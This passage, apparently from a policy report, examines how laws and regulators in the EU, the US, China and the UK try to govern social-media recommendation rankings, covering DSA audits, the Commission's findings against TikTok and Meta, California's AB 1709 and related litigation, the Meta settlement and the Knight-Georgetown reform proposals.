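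In 2026, some auditors declined to judge certain areas. KPMG gave no verdict on TikTok's protection of minors, transparency or reporting tools, because regulators were already investigating them. Deloitte excluded seven risks at the shopping site Shein, some related to how it explains its recommender systems and lets users change them. Deloitte said it couldn't obtain all the relevant information from the Commission's confidential proceedings. The Commission normally keeps its evidence secret too, as Fabbri notes, so the public may learn least about the areas where regulators suspect a breach. Auditors could instead publish the results of their own tests and leave the legal verdict to the regulator.

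Critics also object that the audits check a company's procedures more than their effects. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for approving new weights, and that managers followed it, without looking at any feeds. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports don't establish whether platforms keep users safe. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which argues for direct tests of algorithms, examined four reports from the first round, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. The four reports totaled about 180 pages, which left little room to describe tests of any ranking.

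*Doing Audits Right?* argues that auditors should sample content. To check the cut in the comment weight, an auditor could draw 1,000 posts from the feeds of several hundred users before and after the change, and report what share was hostile each time. The auditor would still need a control group to show that the cut caused any difference. The regulator should set one method for all platforms, because companies now change their reports in ways that make them hard to compare. In 2026, Meta combined its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, cut their length by 45%, and changed how it ranked risks. With a fixed method and secure access to the sample, a second auditor could repeat the measurement, so it would matter less who paid the first auditor.

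## Legal duties, enforcement and proposed rules

An audit may find that a ranking shows people large numbers of harmful posts, but the platform can ignore the finding unless a law requires it to act. Legislators and courts have tried five approaches, all of which leave platforms some control over their rankings.

| Approach | Example | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | DSA Article 27 | The whole ranking |
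| An alternative feed | DSA Article 38 | The default ranking |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Which changes to make, unless the regulator finds them inadequate |
| Limits for minors | California's Assembly Bill 1709 | The ranking for older users |
| Liability for harm | Lawsuits over addictive design | The whole ranking, at the risk of paying damages |

### The European Union's four duties

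Article 27 of the DSA applies to all but the smallest online platforms. A platform must explain in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its recommender systems and why some matter more than others. If it offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them from the feed itself. The article doesn't require platforms to disclose numerical weights, so a platform can comply by explaining that predicted comments count for more than likes without saying how much more.

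Article 38 applies only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. A feed without profiling can still reward engagement. TikTok said in 2023 that its version would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world, so the selection would still depend on other users' behaviour.

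An unnamed Commission official told Politico that 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). With so few users, even a much better version of that feed would barely reduce exposure to harmful videos across the platform.

Articles 34 and 35 also cover the default ranking. Very large platforms must assess "systemic risks" every year, including any that come from the design of their recommender systems, and then reduce them. The law doesn't define the term, but *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) lists the four categories it covers: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, threats to democratic processes and public security, and harm to public health, minors or people's well-being. Under Article 35, the measures platforms take must be reasonable,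 proportionate and effective, and may include testing and adapting their recommender systems.

Companies write their own risk assessments and can define a risk so broadly that the assessment doesn't show how ranking contributes to it. Isola found that Facebook and Instagram did not list well-being as a separate risk, because Meta said it was relevant to all the others. The platforms' reports contained no dedicated analysis of how features built for engagement affect well-being.

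TikTok's 2025 report discussed repeated exposure to similar videos, but it gave a single set of ratings to the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", which it scored as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, spaces out videos that break no rules but could do harm in a series. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the evidence for the lower rating didn't measure exposure to such series. TikTok cited the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed, which can't show whether someone saw five permitted videos about dieting in a row.

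### Findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026 about how these companies' feeds affect users.

| Date | Service | Main objection | Changes demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use | Phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen breaks, adapt the recommender system |
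| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | The same features, with the same effect | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender system less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | The more people engage with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them they see | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve user controls, test the algorithm regularly |

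"Preliminary" means that the Commission has set out its case but has not decided it. The company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, estimates that this would be about $12 billion for Meta, based on its 2025 revenue.

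In February, the European Commission said that TikTok had disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it, and that users could easily dismiss the app's time limits (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July, it added that Meta's parental controls work only if parents have the time and technical skill to use them (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

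TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have direct control over what they see (Engadget, *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*). Meta also disputes the case against it.

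### What the November demand would change

The November findings go furthest into the ranking itself. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit request to see less of something. An invented example shows why that matters:

| Video | Viewing time | Predicted "not interested" | Score |
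|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | +0.40 | −0.20 | **0.20** |
| Cooking | +0.15 | 0 | **0.15** |

The weight-loss video ranks first even though the user has rejected similar ones. Without the viewing-time term, its score falls to −0.20 and the cooking video ranks first. But if the user also tends to like weight-loss videos, and predicted likes add 0.25 to that video's score, it returns to the top at 0.05. TikTok could therefore comply with the most specific of the Commission's demands and still keep showing people the same kind of video.

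The July demand for a "less engagement-oriented" ranking is even vaguer. In the invented feed used earlier, halving the weight on comments left the posts in the same order, but a company could truthfully call that change less engagement-oriented. The regulator would do better to require a specific result. Isola suggests judging TikTok's measures by how often people are shown runs of videos that are harmful because they are repetitive, and by how long those runs last. Auditors could count the runs with test accounts, and TikTok could choose how to shorten them.

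### Can the Commission make these demands stick?

Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA are too vague to support such specific orders. A company should be able to tell from the law what it must do before a regulator punishes it, but the DSA never mentions autoplay, infinite scroll or optimising for engagement. The Commission could have first consulted the public and then issued guidelines on these risks under Article 35. Morgan thinks the findings make more sense as an opening bid in a negotiation.

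His objection is persuasive about autoplay but weaker about ranking, because Article 35 lists adapting recommender systems as a possible measure. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors had also advised platforms to give children's explicit signals priority over their behaviour. TikTok therefore had some warning of the November demand, at least for its younger users, but much less warning that it might have to stop using viewing time to rank videos for everyone.

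The process is also slow, and appeals could add years. The Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine in its case against X. At the same pace, it would decide the February case against TikTok in July 2027, the case against Meta in December 2027 and the For You case in April 2028.

A company can end a case sooner by offering commitments, which become binding if the Commission accepts them. Meta did this in a case about a different issue, its tools for reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions. The Commission accepted its commitments on 30 November 2026, 13 months after the preliminary findings, and gave it four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. For example, Meta promised that users would reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead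 of the previous 11 to 20. Anyone can check that by counting clicks, but checking a promise about ranking would require the kind of testing and internal data described earlier.

The design case against Meta was still open at that point, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, and the Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram. By November, TikTok had faced five accusations under the DSA but no fine. One accusation, made in July, concerned minors' accounts. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that TikTok lets 16- and 17-year-olds make their accounts public, and that its For You feed can then recommend their videos to any user.

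A forthcoming EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, may give consumers the right to turn off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. This right would strengthen the legal case for the demands that have the weakest basis in the DSA.

### American limits on feeds for minors

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so the states have acted first. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states during 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and companies or trade groups challenged many of those in court.

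California's Assembly Bill 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It bars platforms from giving under-16s an "addictive feed", autoplay, and other features that the state's attorney general may add. According to International Business Times UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*, an addictive feed uses information about the user or their device to recommend, select or prioritise user-generated posts. Platforms must verify a user's age before offering these features.

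That definition targets personalisation, whatever the platform personalises for. A feed ranked by predictions of which posts a 15-year-old will still value next month would appear to count as addictive, while a list of the day's most commented posts that is the same for everyone would not, even if it were full of angry posts.

An earlier California law, Senate Bill 976, lets parents consent to such feeds for their children, but AB 1709 does not. TikTok's complaint describes a parent who has set a 30-minute daily limit and decided that a personalised feed of musicians and science educators suits her 15-year-old. She would no longer have that choice, according to the passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

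Google, Meta and TikTok sued separately on 4 November to block AB 1709, and no court had ruled as of 6 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, SB 976 also starts on 1 January, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is expected to hear arguments about that law in spring 2027.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform shows anyone under 18 a feed ranked with their personal data. Minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the restrictions begin 180 days after the rules become final.

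Civil liberties groups are divided over AB 1709. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told California legislators that the law would amount to a full ban on social media for teenagers, because it covers such basic features. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supports the law and says courts have been rejecting the industry's free-speech defence, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026). "Full ban" overstates the law, because under-16s may keep their accounts without the restricted features. But they may have little left to use on TikTok, where most videos come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

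### Is a ranking the platform's own speech?

The companies suing California say that ranking is speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to interfere with speech. In its complaint, Meta refers to its "editorial judgments about how to curate and display" other people's posts, as quoted in *Google, Meta, TikTok sue to block California youth social media law* (2026). TikTok compares its feed to the choices bookshops and television networks make, according to Ortutay's *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children*. California says it aims to protect minors by regulating design features that encourage compulsive use.

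In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation, the Supreme Court majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. The majority expressly left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any independent standards for content.

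Most of the large platforms' rankings fall between these two cases. Facebook's score consisted mainly of predicted reactions, but employees also set penalties for clickbait and misinformation. A company can cite such penalties as evidence of editorial judgement, which is harder to show if it ranks purely by predicted viewing time, even though its staff chose what to predict. The more a company ranks for quality, the stronger its constitutional defence may therefore be against rules that dictate how it ranks.

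In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of SB 976 in force. It reasoned that whether a feed expresses anything depends on how its algorithm works, so a trade association could not settle the question for all its members. This helps explain why the companies now sue individually. To win, they may have to explain their rankings to a court in more detail than they ever have to the public.

A law can be upheld even if ranking counts as speech. Courts apply a less demanding test to laws that apply regardless of content. A ban on personalised feeds for children could reasonably qualify for that test, because it covers posts about football and politics equally. An order to demote angry political posts would have little chance of qualifying. American laws that regulate personalisation or testing are therefore more likely to be upheld than laws that prescribe weights for particular kinds of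 post.

### Does Section 230 protect recommendations?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory video, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. The law predates personalised feeds, and judges disagree about whether it also protects a platform's decision to recommend the video.

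One view is that recommending is part of publishing. Newspapers decide what goes on the front page, and a platform has to put posts in some order. Two federal appeals courts took roughly this view in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), both of which concerned Facebook's alleged role in spreading extremist material.

A third appeals court disagreed in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl died after trying a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court relied on *Moody* to reason that if a platform's ranking is its own expression, then its recommendations are its own speech, and Section 230 protects it only from liability for other people's speech.

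This reasoning is awkward for companies that use both defences, as all three do in California. They can reply that a bookshop uses judgement to choose its stock without becoming the author of every book, and that Congress wrote Section 230 to protect that kind of choice. The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but decided the case on other grounds.

Some members of Congress want to change the law. The Algorithm Accountability Act, introduced in November 2025, would make large platforms take reasonable care to prevent their recommendation algorithms from contributing to physical injuries, and would remove Section 230 as a defence if they failed. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to protect minors from listed harms and let them turn off personalised recommendations. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House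 did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025. The Kids Off Social Media Act would ban personalised recommendations for under-17s.

### Trials and the Meta settlement

Plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of an app instead of the posts on it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial. A verdict like this sets damages for harm but doesn't specify which ranking weights the companies should change. The companies still face thousands of similar suits from individuals, school districts and local governments.

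The states' case against Meta shows how hard it is to target the ranking itself. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let most of the claims proceed, including claims that Meta had misled the public and failed to warn users about addiction. But she dismissed the claims about infinite scroll, autoplay and how Meta's algorithms chose content for young users, according to *AG Ferguson statement on defeating Meta’s attempt to dismiss his lawsuit*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

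The states nevertheless won a change to the feed by negotiation. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement that ended the trial. Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists its main terms:

- Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. (Reports of $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas, as American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) makes clear.)
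- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- Young users can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised for them.
- An independent auditor gets "expansive access to information and resources" and may speak directly to the states' attorneys general.

Parents can also make the non-personalised feed their child's default, according to International Business Times UK. That default could matter more than the option to switch, because few people switch feeds on their own.

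The settlement is also meant to keep rivals from gaining when one company acts alone. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the two-hour limit drops to one hour and Meta pays more. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said the settlement's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". By early November neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined.

The auditor may be the most useful part of the settlement for anyone interested in ranking because, unlike the auditors that platforms hire under the DSA, it can take concerns directly to the officials who brought the case. But the settlement sets no requirements for the default ranking for adults, and the reported terms don't require Meta to give engagement less weight in the personalised feed that teenagers may keep using.

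### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go further than any American or European law. Platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the algorithm uses to describe them, and must not design algorithms that encourage addiction. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

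Some of these rights resemble Europe's, but the rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values" and to display approved content prominently, such as on home screens and lists of trending topics. The state therefore chooses part of the ranking's objective, which is the danger of political control discussed earlier.

The United Kingdom regulates by type of content. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom issued codes for protecting children that took effect in July 2025. Under the codes, platforms whose recommender systems pose enough risk should keep posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and should rank some other harmful material, such as bullying, lower. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The codes give engineers a much clearer target than "systemic risk",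 but they depend heavily on classifiers and do little about videos that are harmful only when watched in a long series.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

Moehring and colleagues, whose 2025 guide the Knight-Georgetown Institute published, think many of these laws ask for the wrong thing. A ban on personalisation treats a thoughtful survey answer and an idle tap as equally suspect. A duty to offer a feed of followed accounts makes no sense on a service without a follow button. Neither does anything about bonuses that reward staff for short-term engagement. Their proposals, which the Institute later developed into model provisions for legislators, would allow personalised feeds but require platforms to show what the feeds are for and whether they work:

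1. Platforms publish the data and weights in their recommender systems, the measures they use for long-term user value, and the measures by which they judge their ranking teams.
2. Users get a choice of recommender systems, at least one of them built for long-term value, and platforms honour what users say they want to see or block.
3. Minors get a feed built for long-term value by default. If a platform knows too little to build one, it must give them a non-personalised feed.
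4. Platforms continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the overall results and have an independent auditor check them.

Moehring and colleagues wrote this core list with American law in mind. For other countries, they would make long-term value the default for adults too, and would also have platforms measure and publish the harm that recommender systems do to groups at particular risk.

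Publishing weights and team targets costs little. Holdouts cost more, but a platform with 100 million users could study a million people by holding out only 1% of them. Small services may have too few users to detect small changes, so a law should exempt them from the fourth duty, perhaps with a size threshold like the DSA's.

Publishing ranking weights helps creators tailor their posts to rank higher, though they have done this even when the weights were secret. Companies can also game the legal duties. A company might publish a weight for surveys and then train its prediction model to favour viewing time, or neglect the old ranking shown to a holdout group so that the new one looks better. The auditor would have to check the models as well as the published numbers.

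**Trade secrets.** Ranking weights are a short list, and a rival can't use them to reproduce a feed without the trained models and the records of user behaviour behind them. X has already published its weights. The metrics a company uses to judge its teams are more sensitive because they reveal its strategy. A regulator could see these metrics in full and publish a summary, but outsiders would then lose much of their ability to check what the company says about itself.

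"Long-term value" is the hardest part of the proposal to enforce. A company could define it as whether people are still using the app after a year, which would favor a feed that is hard to give up. The law could require at least one measure that doesn't depend on use, such as whether people with the new ranking think their time was better or worse spent than people in the holdout do. Disclosure duties may also conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not force platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. A list of ranking weights is more factual and less political than those reports, but companies would almost certainly challenge a requirement to disclose it.

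The proposals also conflict with California's new law. If AB 1709 survives, platforms could not give most teenagers under 16 the personalised, long-term-value feed that Moehring and colleagues want as the default for them. The experiments described earlier support the researchers' position better than the law's, because chronological feeds did little to reduce polarisation and some personalised rankings did better, but those experiments were on adults. A legislator who doubts that companies will build the better feed honestly has a reason to prefer a ban, because it is easier to check whether a feed uses personal data than whether it benefits a child.

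### Has any law changed a ranking?

Laws have led platforms to offer alternatives to their default ranking. The largest platforms introduced feeds without profiling in 2023, when Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to them. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep such a feed once they had chosen it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps kept switching people back. Meta said it would appeal.

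The evidence about default rankings is much weaker. Isola records that after the Commission opened its investigation in 2024, TikTok added online well-being to the risks it assesses and listed measures such as a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. Neither change affects the order of videos, and the timing alone doesn't show that the investigation caused them. TikTok's dispersion system does affect the order, but TikTok announced in December 2021, before the EU had adopted the DSA, that it was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos.

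If TikTok changes its feed only in Europe, researchers could measure the law's effect by running matching test accounts inside and outside the EU before and after the change. If the share of body-image videos shown to these accounts fell from 12% to 6% in Europe and from 12% to 10% elsewhere, about four of the six percentage points would be due to whatever changed only in Europe.
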